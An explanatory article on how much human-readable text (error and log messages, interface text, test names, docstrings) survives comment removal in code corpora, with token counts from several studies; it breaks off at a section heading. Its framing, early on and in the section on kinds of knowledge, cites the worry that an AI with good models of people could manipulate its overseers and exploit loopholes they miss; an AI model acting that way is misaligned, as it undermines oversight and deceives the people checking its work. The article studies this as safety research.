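# Human-readable text that remains in source code after comments are removed

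## What does removing comments take out of a program, and what does it leave?

Source code is the text that programmers write and that a computer translates or runs. Most of it is instructions in a programming language such as Python or JavaScript, but it also contains a lot of ordinary language, including notes to colleagues (called comments), error messages, and the wording of forms and buttons. AI developers train models on large collections of source code, and some of them delete the comments first. The rest of the ordinary language remains, from two-word log lines to whole files of translated interface text.

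The text that remains matters in AI safety because some researchers have proposed training capable systems only on technical material, so that they learn as little as possible about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system with a good psychological model of humans could manipulate them more easily, and that human approval of such a system's work is weaker evidence that the work is good. Source code is a candidate for the technical material, and removing its comments is an obvious first step in limiting what a system could learn from it about people.

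### The parts of a source file

Python's *Lexical analysis*, the chapter of the language's manual on how Python divides up a file, includes a small example with most of the relevant parts. It is a list of the twelve months in Dutch, with an English explanation of the words down the right-hand side. The list's name, `month_names`, is an identifier, which is a name that a programmer gives to a variable, function or class. Each month ('Januari', 'Februari' and so on) is a string literal, which is text that the programmer writes in quotation marks and the program uses as data. The English explanation is a comment, a note for human readers that Python ignores when the program runs. Removing the comments deletes the explanation but leaves all twelve Dutch words.

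Removing comments deletes both prose and other text. Mozilla's *Lexical grammar*, a reference page for JavaScript programmers, describes comments as hints, notes, suggestions or warnings. Matskevich and Gordon (2022), in *Preprocessing Source Code Comments for Linguistic Models*, examined about 3.7 million comments from Python projects and also found copyright notices, mathematical markup and code.

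Not all string literals are human-readable text either. Examples in the Python manual include a pattern that matches dates and the eight bytes that open an image file, neither of which reads as a sentence. The term "leftover text" therefore covers only the human-readable text that remains in a corpus (the collection of files on which a model trains) after comments are removed. It includes the contents of localisation files, which hold a program's interface text in one or more human languages.

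The human-readable text discussed here does not include identifiers, although names such as `month_names` contain English words. *Modeling Vocabulary for Big Code Machine Learning* (Babii, Janes and Robbes, 2019) cites an estimate that identifiers make up 70% of source code. They are excluded because a tool can usually replace them with meaningless names without changing what the program does, whereas the wording of an error message is part of what the program does.

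A token is one unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a symbol, and its size depends on how the text is split. Python's parser (the component that works out the structure of a program) receives a whole quoted sentence as a single token. Babii and colleagues, who trained language models on code, counted the words inside each string separately, because treating each string as one token would have roughly doubled their vocabulary. Many language models use tokens smaller than a word. A twelve-word message can therefore be one token, twelve tokens or more. Token counts from two studies are comparable only if both studies split text the same way.

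### From file to tokens and back

A comment remover first has to find the comments, and the reliable way is to divide the file by the language's own rules. TC39's *ECMAScript Language*, the standard that defines JavaScript, gives these rules for that language. Software that follows them reads the file from left to right and, at each point, takes the longest stretch of characters that forms a valid unit. Some units are tokens: identifiers, literals, punctuation and reserved words such as `if`. Others are white space, line ends or comments. A comment either starts with `//` and runs to the end of the line, or starts with `/*` and runs to the next `*/`.

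The tool then goes through these units in order, skips the comments and writes out everything else.

Matskevich and Gordon point out that the standard Python parsers discard comments as they read. A tool that deletes comments and leaves the rest of the file unchanged therefore needs a scanner that identifies them. Python's standard *tokenize* module returns comments as tokens alongside the others, which also makes it useful for programs that display code in colour.

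Removing comments should not change what a program does, because the language ignores them, but there are a few exceptions. Python reads a comment at the top of a file that names the file's character encoding. In JavaScript, a comment that spans several lines counts as a line end. If such a comment sits between `return` and the value to return, JavaScript ends the statement at `return` and the function returns nothing. Deleting the comment together with its line break makes the function return the value. A careful tool leaves a line break in the comment's place. GitHub's *parser pre process*, the code of one comment remover, replaces comments with newlines so that line and column positions still match the original file.

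String literals stay because the program uses them. In JavaScript, each one becomes a value that the program prints, stores, sends to a server or compares with something a user typed. Deleting the text of an error message gives the user a blank error, and deleting the string in a test such as `status === "closed"` stops the program from running. Babii and colleagues therefore treat comments and strings separately when preparing a corpus. A developer can keep both, replace only the comments, or also replace the strings with a placeholder (a fixed marker such as "str"). Replacing the strings removes information from the model's input that removing comments leaves in place.

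### Why a text search fails

It is tempting to skip all this and simply delete everything from two slashes to the end of the line. Consider what that does to a line with a web address in it:

```js
const help = "https://example.org/bereavement"; // check this link
```

A search for `//` finds its first match inside the web address. Deleting the rest of the line leaves `const help = "https:`, which causes a syntax error because the string has no closing quotation mark. A JavaScript parser avoids this mistake because it treats those slashes as part of the string, where almost any character may appear. Similarly, a hash sign in Python starts a comment only outside a string, so `"Ticket #12"` contains no comment.

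A better tool, such as the remover on GitHub, records at each character whether it is outside a string, inside an ordinary string or inside one that spans several lines. It separates the two kinds of string because one quotation mark closes an ordinary string but not a multi-line one. The tool also has to track comments, because otherwise it would treat the apostrophe in a comment such as "don't change this" as the start of a string.

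Even a tool that recognizes strings can fail in JavaScript, where a slash may mean division or open a search pattern, and only the surrounding grammar determines which. For example, the search pattern `/[/*]/` contains `/*`, the two characters that normally open a long comment, so the tool would delete everything from there to the next `*/`. Such errors matter for a training corpus because they leave some comments in place and delete some working code and strings.

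### A worked example

The following JavaScript, an invented example, closes the account of a customer who has died. It contains one instance of each main kind of text.

```js
/** Close the account of a deceased customer */
function closeAccount(account, requester) {
  // Ask legal before changing this
  if (!requester.isSpouse && !requester.isChild) {
    throw new Error("Only a spouse or child may close this account");
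  }
  account.open = false;
  log.info("Account %s closed", account.id);
}

const notice =
  "We are sorry for your loss. A relative can close this account.";

test("refuses a stranger who claims to be the widow", () => {
  expect(() => closeAccount(account, stranger)).toThrow();
});
```

The first line is a documentation comment, which describes a function for its users. JavaScript treats it like any other comment. Among the strings, the exception message is the text attached to an error the program raises, and the log message is a line the program writes to record what it is doing. Its `%s` is a slot for the account number. The last string names a test, a short piece of code that checks whether the function works correctly.

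| Text | Kind | Words | After comment removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the account of a deceased customer | documentation comment | 7 | gone |
| Ask legal before changing this | comment | 5 | gone |
| Only a spouse or child may close this account | exception message | 9 | still there |
| Account %s closed | log message | 2 | still there |
| We are sorry for your loss. A relative can close this account. | interface text | 12 | still there |
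| refuses a stranger who claims to be the widow | test name | 9 | still there |

Removing comments deletes 12 words from the example and leaves 32, not counting the `%s`. The example illustrates the kinds of text that occur, but its proportions are not typical. In the 14,436 projects that Babii and colleagues processed, comments accounted for roughly five times as many tokens as strings did.

Identifiers such as `isSpouse`, `isChild` and `stranger` also remain, and a reader could guess much of the function's purpose from those names alone.

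### The docstring exception

Write the same function in Python and the documentation comment changes its nature:

```python
def close_account(account, requester):
    """Close the account of a deceased customer."""
    if not (requester.is_spouse or requester.is_child):
        raise PermissionError("Only a spouse or child may close this account")
    account.open = False
```

In the Python version, the description is a docstring, written in quotation marks. *PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001), the Python community's guide to docstrings, defines a docstring as a string literal that comes first in a module (a single Python file), function, class or method. The description and the exception message are the same kind of token, so a tool that removes only comment tokens will keep both, including the seven words that disappeared from the JavaScript version.

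Matskevich and Gordon wrote their own extraction code to count docstrings as comments. Docstrings made up 24% of the comments in the larger of their two collections (592,063 of 2,436,575) and 29% in the other (365,083 of 1,276,558). Without a separate rule for docstrings, a remover would miss about a quarter of what most people would call comments in Python. These percentages are shares of items, not words, so they do not show how much text the remover would miss.

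The separate rule for docstrings has to go by position. A function named `remove_comments_and_docstrings`, which circulates on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, goes through the tokens one at a time and leaves out every comment. It also leaves out any string that comes right after an indentation or the end of a statement, since that string stands on a line of its own. It does the same with any string that begins at the left margin, which catches the description at the top of a file. It writes every other string back unchanged, as a second copy on Hugging Face shows.

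This rule of thumb can fail on legal Python. A docstring stays if the whole function is on one line, because the token before the docstring is a colon. The rule also removes strings that the program needs if they are part of a long list and sit flush against the left margin. How often either happens in real code is an empirical question.

Unlike removing ordinary comments, removing docstrings can also change how a program behaves. Python keeps each docstring in an attribute called `__doc__` while the program runs, and other code can read it. Goodger and van Rossum recommend that a stand-alone script's docstring double as the help text shown when someone runs the script with the wrong arguments. Removing the docstring from a script that follows this advice removes the help text too. If a function contains only a docstring, removing it leaves an empty body, which Python does not accept.

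Tool builders who handle comments and docstrings can easily overlook the other prose in source code. The documentation for NVIDIA's *utils.text_utils*, a set of text-processing functions, describes one function as extracting "all natural text in source", which it defines as comments plus docstrings. That definition leaves out other strings, such as the message "We are sorry for your loss".

### Three kinds of knowledge about people

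The account-closing example helps to distinguish three kinds of knowledge about people that someone might want to keep out of a corpus. The first is command of a human language, including its vocabulary, grammar and idiom. The second is facts about human life and society, such as that people marry, die, own things and have lawyers. The third is a human model, which is an AI system's representation of how people think, what they want or how they behave. The worry about manipulation is mostly about human models. Kumar and Garrabrant have in mind a system that can predict its overseers' mistakes and the loopholes they will overlook, and good grammar or a list of facts about marriage would not help a system much with that.

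All the leftover text in the example is in English, so it all offers some practice in the language. Beyond that, the log message "Account %s closed" shows little more than the terse style in which programs report events. A reader who saw only this line would learn nothing about customers, families or death.

"Only a spouse or child may close this account" adds facts about society. Some institutions hold things on a person's behalf, and certain relatives can act where other people cannot. In many countries, though, the power to settle a dead person's affairs belongs to an executor, who may not be a relative. Such text records the rule that one firm chose to enforce, and a model that learned it as a general rule would be wrong.

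The interface text is harder to classify. Using "loss" to mean a death in "We are sorry for your loss" is a matter of language, while offering condolences to the bereaved is a social custom. The writer presumably also pictured a grieving person and chose the words with their feelings in mind. It is unclear whether the sentence therefore carries knowledge of how people feel. A system could learn the custom only as a formula, a phrase that appears near accounts of dead customers, without representing grief at all. The wording alone is not enough to tell whether a system would learn anything beyond the formula.

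The test name, in which a stranger claims to be the widow, comes closest to material for a human model. The word "claims" separates what a person says from what is true, and the situation makes sense only if some people will lie about who they are to get a dead man's money. The name's nine words convey a motive, a deception and an expected response, in a part of the code that customers never see.

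A human model is something inside a system, so none of these strings is one. Text can at most supply the material from which training builds a human model. Nine words would not be enough, and whether millions of such fragments would be is a separate question.

Comment removal deletes text based on where the programmer put it, regardless of what it says. The comment "Ask legal before changing this" contains a fact about companies, that they have lawyers whose approval matters, and rests on a guess that a colleague might otherwise make the change without asking. It is removed because it follows two slashes, and the same warning would have stayed if the programmer had put it in a log message.

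## How much text is left across a whole corpus?

Removing comments left 32 of the 44 words in the account-closing example, a far higher proportion than in a real corpus. The best available count comes from Babii and colleagues, who studied 14,436 Java projects. Based on their totals, strings make up about 8.5% of what remains after comments are removed. That figure includes quoted text that a person couldn't read as language, so the share of human-readable text in those files is probably lower.

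### The count for Java

Babii and colleagues measured how each choice about preparing the corpus changed its size. They removed spaces, tabs and line breaks and counted the remaining tokens, treating each word in a comment or string as one token. They counted again after replacing each comment with a placeholder, and a third time after doing the same to each string.

| Version of the corpus | Tokens (millions) | Distinct words (millions) |
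|---|---|---|
| Comments and strings kept | 1,806.7 | 11.36 |
| Comments replaced | 1,238.2 | 10.75 |
| Comments and strings replaced | 1,133.1 | 9.50 |

Based on those totals, comments account for about 569 million tokens and strings for about 105 million. Strings make up 5.8% of the corpus before comments are removed and 8.5% afterward. Removing comments leaves 16% of the combined text in comments and strings.

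That 16% may understate how much of the information survives, because some comments are copyright notices, and programmers often paste the same one at the top of every file. Deleting ten thousand copies of one notice removes many tokens but very little information. The Java totals do not separate such notices from other comments.

The 105 million tokens average about 7,300 per project. If they were all ordinary words, they would fill about a thousand novels of 100,000 words each.

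The share changes a little with the definition of a token. Babii and colleagues also counted the corpus after splitting compound words (`closeAccount` becomes "close" and "account"), after splitting numbers into digits, and after applying byte-pair encoding. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units, here 10,000 times. Common words end up as single tokens and rare words as several pieces. The last two columns below are again calculated from the counts.

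| How the text was split | Tokens after comment removal (millions) | Of which in strings (millions) | Share in strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| At white space only | 1,238 | 105 | 8.5% |
| Compound words too | 2,246 | 158 | 7.1% |
| Compound words and numbers | 2,295 | 170 | 7.4% |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2,328 | 175 | 7.5% |

Strings make up a smaller share under the finer splits because compound words are more common in code than in messages. Byte-pair encoding is closest to the way many language models divide text, so 7.5% is the better estimate of strings' share of a model's input. If that share held for a corpus with a trillion such tokens after comment removal, 75 billion of them would be in strings.

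One row of the paper's results, for a version that keeps capital letters, is unreliable. One of its totals disagrees with the percentage printed beside it, probably because of a wrong digit. Using the printed totals, strings make up 27% of the tokens left after comments are removed. Working back from the percentage instead gives 8% to 9%, in line with the other rows.

### Errors in both directions

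Assuming the totals include the placeholders that replace strings, the count of 105 million string tokens is too low by one for every string in the corpus. Replacing a twelve-word message with a placeholder lowers the total by only eleven, and replacing a one-word string does not lower it at all. Many of the one-word strings missed this way are codes, such as the "closed" that a program compares with an account's status, and missing them does not make a count of prose less accurate. But button labels such as "Cancel" are missed too. Correcting the count would require the number of strings, which the totals do not include.

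Strings that aren't prose, however, inflate the count. Web addresses, file paths, date patterns and database queries all appear in quotation marks, and some contain enough spaces to be counted as several words.

Such material seems to be common, judging by the vocabulary figures. Replacing the strings removed about 1.25 million distinct words from the corpus, while replacing the comments removed 0.60 million, even though the comments held more than five times as many tokens. Part of the difference arises because Babii and colleagues replaced the comments first, so a word that occurred in both comments and strings, but nowhere else, disappeared only when the strings were replaced.

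Even so, 1.25 million is far more than any writer's vocabulary. When Babii and colleagues split compound words and numbers and ignored capitalization, replacing the strings eliminated only about 0.33 million words. Most of the 1.25 million were therefore compounds, numbers and words that differed only in capitalization.

The vocabulary figures show that strings contain a great many codes, but they don't show what proportion of the tokens is prose. A million codes that each occur once would add a million entries to the vocabulary but make up only about 1% of the 105 million tokens. The rest could still be ordinary sentences built from a few thousand common words.

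Before counting, Babii and colleagues also discarded files with too many non-English words, which they defined as words containing a character outside the basic English set. The limit was 0.6% of the words in code, or 1.9% of the words in code and strings. This removed 0.62% of files. Many came from projects written entirely in another language, and the rest were localisation or test files, which are among the more likely places to find human-readable text.

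This filter removed about 30 million tokens, including white space. (The paper appears to have swapped the totals for the filtered and unfiltered corpora, since it gives the filtered one the larger total.) If all of them had been string text, which is impossible, restoring them would raise the share of strings after comment removal from 8.5% to 10.6%, so the filter's actual effect is smaller than that. The filter also misses a lot of foreign text. For example, it accepts the Spanish message "No se puede cerrar la cuenta" ("The account cannot be closed") as English because the message has no accented letters.

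A larger omission is text outside Java files. Java programs commonly keep translated interface text in separate localisation files, so a count of Java files misses nearly all of it. A developer who trains on whole repositories, including these files, would have more leftover text than the 8.5% figure includes.

### Other programming languages

*Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues, 2020), a peer-reviewed follow-up, reports that replacing comments cut a Java corpus from 1.89 billion tokens to 1.26 billion, close to the earlier result. Its 13,362 training projects come from the same collection as the earlier figures. Together with the 1,074 projects set aside for testing and other purposes, they total exactly 14,436. The agreement therefore shows that a second round of processing gave similar totals, but not whether other Java code has similar proportions.

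Karampatsis and colleagues also collected 4,601 projects in C and 27,535 in Python. They report similar vocabulary findings for those languages but give no string counts.

Their paper shows that a corpus that supposedly includes strings may be missing the longer ones. Before training their models, they removed comments and kept strings, but the tool that divided up the Java code replaced every string of 15 characters or more with an empty one. A short label such as "Invalid date" survived, but all four strings in the account-closing example would have been lost, including the log message "Account %s closed". Such a corpus contains strings but hardly any sentences, so the behaviour of a model trained on it would be poor evidence about what models learn from leftover text.

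For a wider range of languages, there is only a loose upper limit on how much text remains. In *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code and its Application*, Rahman (2018) removed the comments from 134 projects in seven languages and counted three kinds of token that carry no prose: separators such as brackets and semicolons, keywords such as `if`, and operators such as plus signs. Together they made up 41% of tokens in Ruby, 53% in Python, 59% in Java and 61% in JavaScript and C#. The remaining 39% to 59%, depending on the language, were names, numbers and strings.

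The Java figure of 8.5% would be below that ceiling even if it were three times as large. If Rahman's tool counted each quoted sentence as one token, as such tools usually do, the ceiling applies to the number of strings, not the number of words in them.

The amount of text left probably differs between languages. JavaScript often runs the visible part of a website, where much of the code displays text, while C is common in device drivers and other software that most users never see. In Python, the amount would depend heavily on whether the tool also removes docstrings, a choice that does not arise in Java.

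### Which human languages the strings are in

*Data hound* (Buzatu, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, covers many more files than the earlier work. It examines 3.35 million Java files from The Heap, a collection built for testing code models on files outside their training data. The thesis measures which human languages occur in the code, but not how much text there is.

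The method first uses a parser called Tree-sitter to turn each file into a tree that labels every piece, so that the program can pick out the strings, comments and names. The program strips out programming tags, then slides a small window along the text. At each position, it runs a language detector called FastText, which returns the three most likely languages with a confidence score for each. Most characters fall inside several overlapping windows, so the program combines the scores for each character and assigns the best language if it passes a threshold. If none does, the program runs a second detector, pycld2, on a window with that character in the middle. If neither detector identifies a language, the character is left unlabeled.

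About 92.4% of the strings that contained a single language were in English. Chinese followed at 1.3%, then German and Danish at 1.1% each. Latin made up 0.6%, more than Dutch.

Buzatu found that many of the strings labelled as Latin contained UUIDs (long codes that programs generate to label records) or placeholders for values in log messages. In comments, the language detector had labelled the marker `$NON-NLS-1$` as Galician, a language spoken in north-western Spain. The programming tool Eclipse uses this marker when preparing software for translation.

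The Danish figure looks doubtful as well. Only 170 files were written wholly in Danish, compared with 433 in German and 1,355 in Spanish, yet Danish had as many individual strings as German and more than Spanish. Short strings misidentified as Danish seem a more likely explanation than Danish programmers putting more text in strings.

Strings wrongly labeled as English would be much harder to notice. A language detector chooses among languages and has no category for code. If it labels `Content-Type` or `SELECT id FROM users` as English, the result looks normal. The 92.4% is therefore reasonable evidence that English dominates the text in Java strings, but it doesn't measure how many of those strings are sentences.

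Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu (2026), in *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here*, sampled newly added files on GitHub for every month from January 2015 to May 2025. Over that period, the proportion of files with non-English strings rose from 3.2% to 9.6%. The proportion with non-English names hardly changed, and was still only 0.28% in 2025.

A second sample, balanced across five programming languages, shows how much the trend varies. The figures are the percentage of files with non-English text.

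| Language | Strings, 2015 | Strings, 2025 | Comments, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 4.0 | 13.2 | 22.0 |
| JavaScript | 4.2 | 12.7 | 19.7 |
| TypeScript | 1.6 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Python ended the period at 13.3% for strings, almost the same as Java. These percentages also don't measure how much text there is, because a file with one Chinese button label counts the same as a file with five hundred. They do suggest that the filter that removed 0.62% of files from the older Java corpus, which Babii and colleagues reused for their 2019 count, would probably remove a larger share of files collected now, and more leftover text with them.

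Comment removal may also work less well on projects whose developers write in languages other than English. In a random sample of Chinese projects, Bhuiyan and colleagues found that 40% had Chinese comments and 60% had Chinese in the code itself, mostly in strings. Of the Russian projects, 40% had Russian comments and 28% had Russian in the code. The study covered only 30 projects in all, too few to support a general claim.

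### Telling a sentence from a code

To measure how much human-readable text 105 million string tokens contain, a program would have to decide whether each string is natural language. *Natural Language or Not (NLoN)* (Mäntylä, Calefato and Claes, 2018) presents a tool for a closely related task, separating natural language from everything else in messages between software developers.

The tool reduces each piece of text to numbers and combines them into a score. Some of the numbers record which three-character sequences occur in the text. Sequences such as "the" and "ing" are typical of English, while `();` suggests code. Another 11 numbers describe broader features. Two people labelled examples by hand, and a statistical method called Lasso regression used those labels to set each number's weight, giving zero weight to numbers that add little.

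Mäntylä and colleagues report results between 0.976 and 0.987 on three sources of text. The measure is the probability that the tool rates a randomly chosen piece of natural language higher than a randomly chosen piece of something else, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. When they trained the tool on one source and tested it on another, the best results ranged from 0.913 to 0.980. The drop matters here because strings in source code would be another new source, and probably a harder one, since many are only two or three words long and short texts are harder for any detector to classify. Bhuiyan and colleagues had this problem with the language detector they had used for developers' discussions. It did worse than a Google service on 1,000 short texts taken from code, so they used the Google service for code.

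Definitions of natural language also differ. Mäntylä and colleagues give log messages as an example of what their tool should separate from natural language, but log messages are one of the main kinds of text left after comments are removed. A detector trained on those labels could reject "Account 4417 closed" and be correct under those labels, but the resulting count would omit much of the remaining text.

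Even a good detector can give an inaccurate total if prose is rare. Suppose that a tool recognises 95% of sentences and wrongly accepts 5% of codes. If 20 strings in every 100 are sentences, it accepts 19 of them and 4 codes, so its total of 23 is close to the true number. If only 5 in 100 are sentences, it accepts about 5 sentences and about 5 codes, so its total is nearly double the true number. Nobody can tell which case applies without already knowing roughly how common prose is. To solve this, people can check a random sample of the strings the tool accepted and another of those it rejected, then use the two error rates to correct the total.

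Programmers have already separated some interface text from internal strings. The `$NON-NLS-1$` marker that caused the Galician error indicates to Eclipse that a string on that line does not need translating, usually because no user will read it. In projects that use the marker carefully, it distinguishes the two kinds of text better than most detectors could. But the marker is a comment, so anyone counting the text would have to read the markers before removing the comments.

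### Code written by AI tools

The main Java count dates from 2019, before AI tools generated a significant amount of code. A corpus collected now would contain a lot of AI-generated code, which could change the amount of text in strings.

Bhuiyan and colleagues briefly cite earlier research that found more inline comments in code from tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT than in code written by people. They make no such comparison for strings. Extra comments would not affect the 8.5%, which is a share of the text left after comments are removed.

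They also suggest that AI tools have contributed to the growth of non-English text in code, since programmers can now give instructions in their own language. The rise in such text in Python, JavaScript and Java after 2022 fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with another they mention. At about the same time, GitHub reported that most new contributors came from regions where English is not the main language. A trend across all files cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

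AI tools could increase or decrease the amount of text in strings. A tool that readily adds error handling and tests would produce more exception messages and test names for each line of working code. A tool that people use mainly for short scripts might produce fewer. None of the corpus studies described here separates AI-written files from the rest. To test the effect directly, researchers could give the same programming tasks to people and to AI tools, remove the comments and docstrings, and compare the number of words in strings per thousand tokens of code.

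### The count nobody has made

None of these studies measures what the strings reveal about people. Babii and colleagues counted tokens, Buzatu and Bhuiyan and colleagues identified languages, and the detector from Mäntylä and colleagues separates language from other text. Their methods would treat "Account %s closed" and "refuses a stranger who claims to be the widow" as equivalent, or at most record that one is longer. For someone who wants to keep human models out of a corpus, the difference between those two strings matters more than the total amount of text.

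A count that captured it would not be especially difficult:

1. Take whole repositories, including localisation files, in the mix of programming languages that a developer would actually train on.
2. Remove the comments and docstrings and collect all the text that is left, identifiers excepted.
3. Pick words at random from that text and have two people read the full string around each one. Picking words, and not strings, gives long passages their proper weight.
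4. Have each reader decide whether the string is human-readable. If it is, they record whether it offers only practice in a language, states a fact about human life or society, or depends on what somebody wants, believes, feels or is likely to do.
5. Report how often the two readers agreed, then multiply the shares by the total number of tokens.

The sample would have to be fairly large. Bhuiyan and colleagues drew 385 files a month, the usual number for a margin of error of five percentage points. If 1% of strings depended on somebody's motives or beliefs, a sample of 385 strings would contain about four of them. Measuring a share of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 strings, and somewhat more in practice because strings from the same project tend to be similar. Two people could label that many short strings in a few weeks.

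The fourth step is the difficult one because readers will disagree about strings such as "We are sorry for your loss". It may be better to report a range, with a low figure for the strings that both readers picked out and a high figure for those that either picked out. If the share were 1%, the Java corpus would contain about a million tokens of such text, roughly ten novels' worth, and the hypothetical trillion-token corpus would contain 750 million.

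## What do log lines, error messages and test names say?

Software researchers have read thousands of log messages, error checks and test names, mostly to help programmers write better ones. Their studies suggest that the text programmers write for each other is mostly about programs. Statements about people are most likely to appear in error messages and in tests written in plain English. How common they are there depends on what the software is for.

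### Log messages

*Characterizing the Natural Language Descriptions in Software Logging Statements* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) covers ten Java projects and seven C# projects, with 28.5 million lines of code in total. The projects contained 115,159 logging statements, of which 82,476 included a description in words. More than 90% of the descriptions had ten tokens or fewer.

Their table of projects also lists the number of tokens in each project's descriptions, which total 433,767. That averages about 5 tokens per description and about 15 per thousand lines of code, as calculated here from the table.

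The same arithmetic gives roughly 30 tokens per thousand lines for the Java projects and 4 for the C# ones. The Java projects are mostly server software, such as databases and message brokers. These programs run unattended, so the log may be the only record of why they failed. The C# projects include code libraries and programming tools, which need logs less. The gap may therefore reflect the kind of software more than the language.

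Three researchers each read a random sample of 383 messages with the surrounding code and labelled each message by its purpose. They settled disagreements by discussion. In the examples below, `{}` is a slot for a value, like `%s`.

| What the message describes | Share of sample | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An operation that has finished, is under way or is about to start | 37.3% | "Waiting for NM to stop.." |
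| An error | 39.2% | "Unable to get a jobId" |
| The meaning of a variable, function or branch of the code | 23.5% | "MessageID: {}" |

These categories record how a message relates to the code around it, so the lack of a category for people doesn't show that no message mentioned them. Both "Account %s closed", from the account-closing example, and an invented message such as "Customer withdrew consent" would count as finished operations.

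The choice of projects limits the evidence more seriously. All 17 are infrastructure or tools for programmers, and none handles shopping, payroll or hospital records. The sample is good evidence that log text in infrastructure software is about machines, but weak evidence about log text in software that serves the public.

### How much of the wording is new?

He and colleagues also tested how predictable the wording was, using n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. Log descriptions were generally easier to predict than ordinary English. But a model trained on one Java project did clearly worse on the other nine projects than on unseen messages from its own. Programmers reuse phrases within a project, and those phrases differ between projects.

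Much of the repetition is within a single file. In Hive, a data warehouse, one file contains the message "Exception writing to internal frame buffer" 366 times. Across the Java projects, 29% of two-word sequences in log descriptions occurred in only one file, compared with 16% of two-token sequences in the code as a whole. Part of that gap is probably because there is far less log text than code, and a smaller sample has a larger share of sequences that occur just once. Counting only sequences that occurred at least twice, the figures were 10% and 7%.

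An experiment by He and colleagues shows how closely the messages follow the code. For each message, they took the ten lines of code above it, found the most similar ten lines elsewhere in the same project, and copied the message that went with them. Depending on the project, roughly 37% to 69% of the words in the copied message also appeared in the real one. Some of those matches must be exact repeats like the one in Hive. Even so, a message that someone could guess from the code probably adds little about people beyond what the code already contains.

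Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Are They All Good?*, studied whether log messages were clear to the people who had to use them. After interviewing 17 software practitioners, they judged 2,702 messages from nine Java systems on structure, information and wording. They found that 38.1% fell short on at least one of the three, and that length made a large difference:

| Words in the message | Adequate on all three |
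|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 7.4% |
| 6 to 10 | 80.6% |
| More than 35 | 62.5% |

The shortest messages, such as "Started.", nearly always failed because they gave too little information. In that example, the reader can't tell what started. A model trained on source code would have an advantage over the practitioners because it would see the code next to the message, while someone reading a log usually sees only the message.

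A few of the messages that Li and colleagues quote reveal something about the people who wrote them. In "Added to offline, CURRENTLY NEVER CLEARED!!!", the capitals and exclamation marks suggest that the programmer was alarmed or annoyed by a known fault. Another message includes the words "If you need to send the error code and message to the client", followed by instructions, which shows that its writer had thought about what a reader might be trying to do.

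Of the log messages quoted in the two studies, these come closest to material for a model of a human, specifically a programmer. Practitioners regard both habits as faults. Three interviewees wanted neutral wording, and Li and colleagues use the message with the instructions as an example of one to shorten. They rated the wording of 28.1% of messages inadequate, but that figure also includes spelling mistakes, bad grammar and obscure abbreviations, so it does not show how many messages were emotional.

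Some log messages describe their own program incorrectly. *Defects4Log* (2025) collects 164 real defects in logging code, including an incorrectly worded message in HBase, a distributed database.

Some log messages may also now be written for language models. *ReLog* (2026) presents a tool that generates log statements to help a language model find bugs, with less emphasis on making them readable to people. If programmers leave these statements in published code, later corpora will contain log lines that one model wrote for another.

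### Human words for machine parts

Programmers have borrowed many words from human life. The first two messages below come from He and colleagues, and the other two from Li and colleagues. The meanings are the usual technical ones.

| Message | Word | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| "Close consumer on A" | consumer | a program that receives messages |
| "Forget: {}" | forget | deleting the record of a transaction |
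| "No family specified, will execute for all families." | family | most likely a group of columns in a database |
| "Pinging a master {} but we do not exists on it" | master, we | the server that coordinates the others, and the program itself |

Searching a corpus for words such as "family" would find many messages that have nothing to do with people and miss some that do, such as "Account %s closed". Anyone counting text about people would need readers who know the software, or who can at least see the surrounding code.

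These messages offer practice in English, but they give some ordinary words technical meanings. A "family" can be a group of database columns, and a "consumer" can be a program that reads messages from a queue. The metaphors still preserve a little social knowledge. A master server directs other servers, so a reader who knew nothing about masters could learn from the code that the word is associated with giving orders, but would still be far from understanding why anyone obeys them.

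### Error messages

After writing a log message, a program carries on with its next instruction, but an exception interrupts it. When a check fails, the program creates an error with a message and leaves the current function. The error then passes up the chain of calling functions until some part of the program handles it. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) explains that signalling an error explicitly lets callers deal with it and prevents later failures that are hard to diagnose.

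A programmer who writes an exception message often doesn't know who will read it, because the code that handles the exception may show the message to a user, write it to a log or discard it. In *Throwing an Exception Without Proper Context Is a Bad Habit* (2015), a programmer describes finding "File doesn't exist" in the logs of a live system, with no indication of which file was missing or why the program needed it.

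Evidence on the length of exception messages is indirect. *An Empirical Study of Software Exceptions in the Field using Search Logs* (2020) measured web searches about exceptions, which often include text from the message. The searches averaged 12.7 words for C#, 9.3 for Python and 8.5 for Java. If the messages are about as long, they are longer than the average log description. But people add and drop words when they search, and many of the messages come from the programming language's own software, so they would not appear in the source code of projects that use the language.

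A log message usually reports an event, while an exception message often states a requirement that was not met, in most cases one about data or the state of a machine. *exLong* (2024), which presents a tool for testing exceptions, quotes a message from the email-testing program GreenMail that begins "Unsupported atom". An atom is a unit of text in an email command.

Requirements can also concern people. The following invented Java method enforces an age limit:

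```java
/** @throws OrderException if the customer is under 18 */
void buyWine(Customer customer) {
  if (customer.age() < 18) {
    throw new OrderException("You must be 18 or over to buy wine");
  }
  cart.add(wine);
}
```

The method contains the same rule in its documentation comment, its condition and its message. *Documentation vs. Code Patterns* (2026) describes such `@throws` notes as one of the most structured forms of documentation for exceptions in Java. If the comment were removed and the message replaced, a reader could still infer nearly all of the rule from `customer.age() < 18` and the function name `buyWine`.

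"You must be 18 or over to buy wine" is a fact about society that holds only in some places, since the age is 21 in the United States. A message about consent, such as "A parent must agree before a child under 13 can join", also reflects the idea that a person's agreement can make an action acceptable, and that some people are too young to agree for themselves.

A reader can infer from a message such as "Pay your fines before borrowing another book" that some people would otherwise not pay, but only if the reader already understands something about people. Such rules reflect somebody's model of how people behave, without the reasoning behind it. A system would learn a lot about what institutions allow from ten thousand such rules, but it might still be poor at predicting which customers would try to get round them.

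### How often do error checks concern people?

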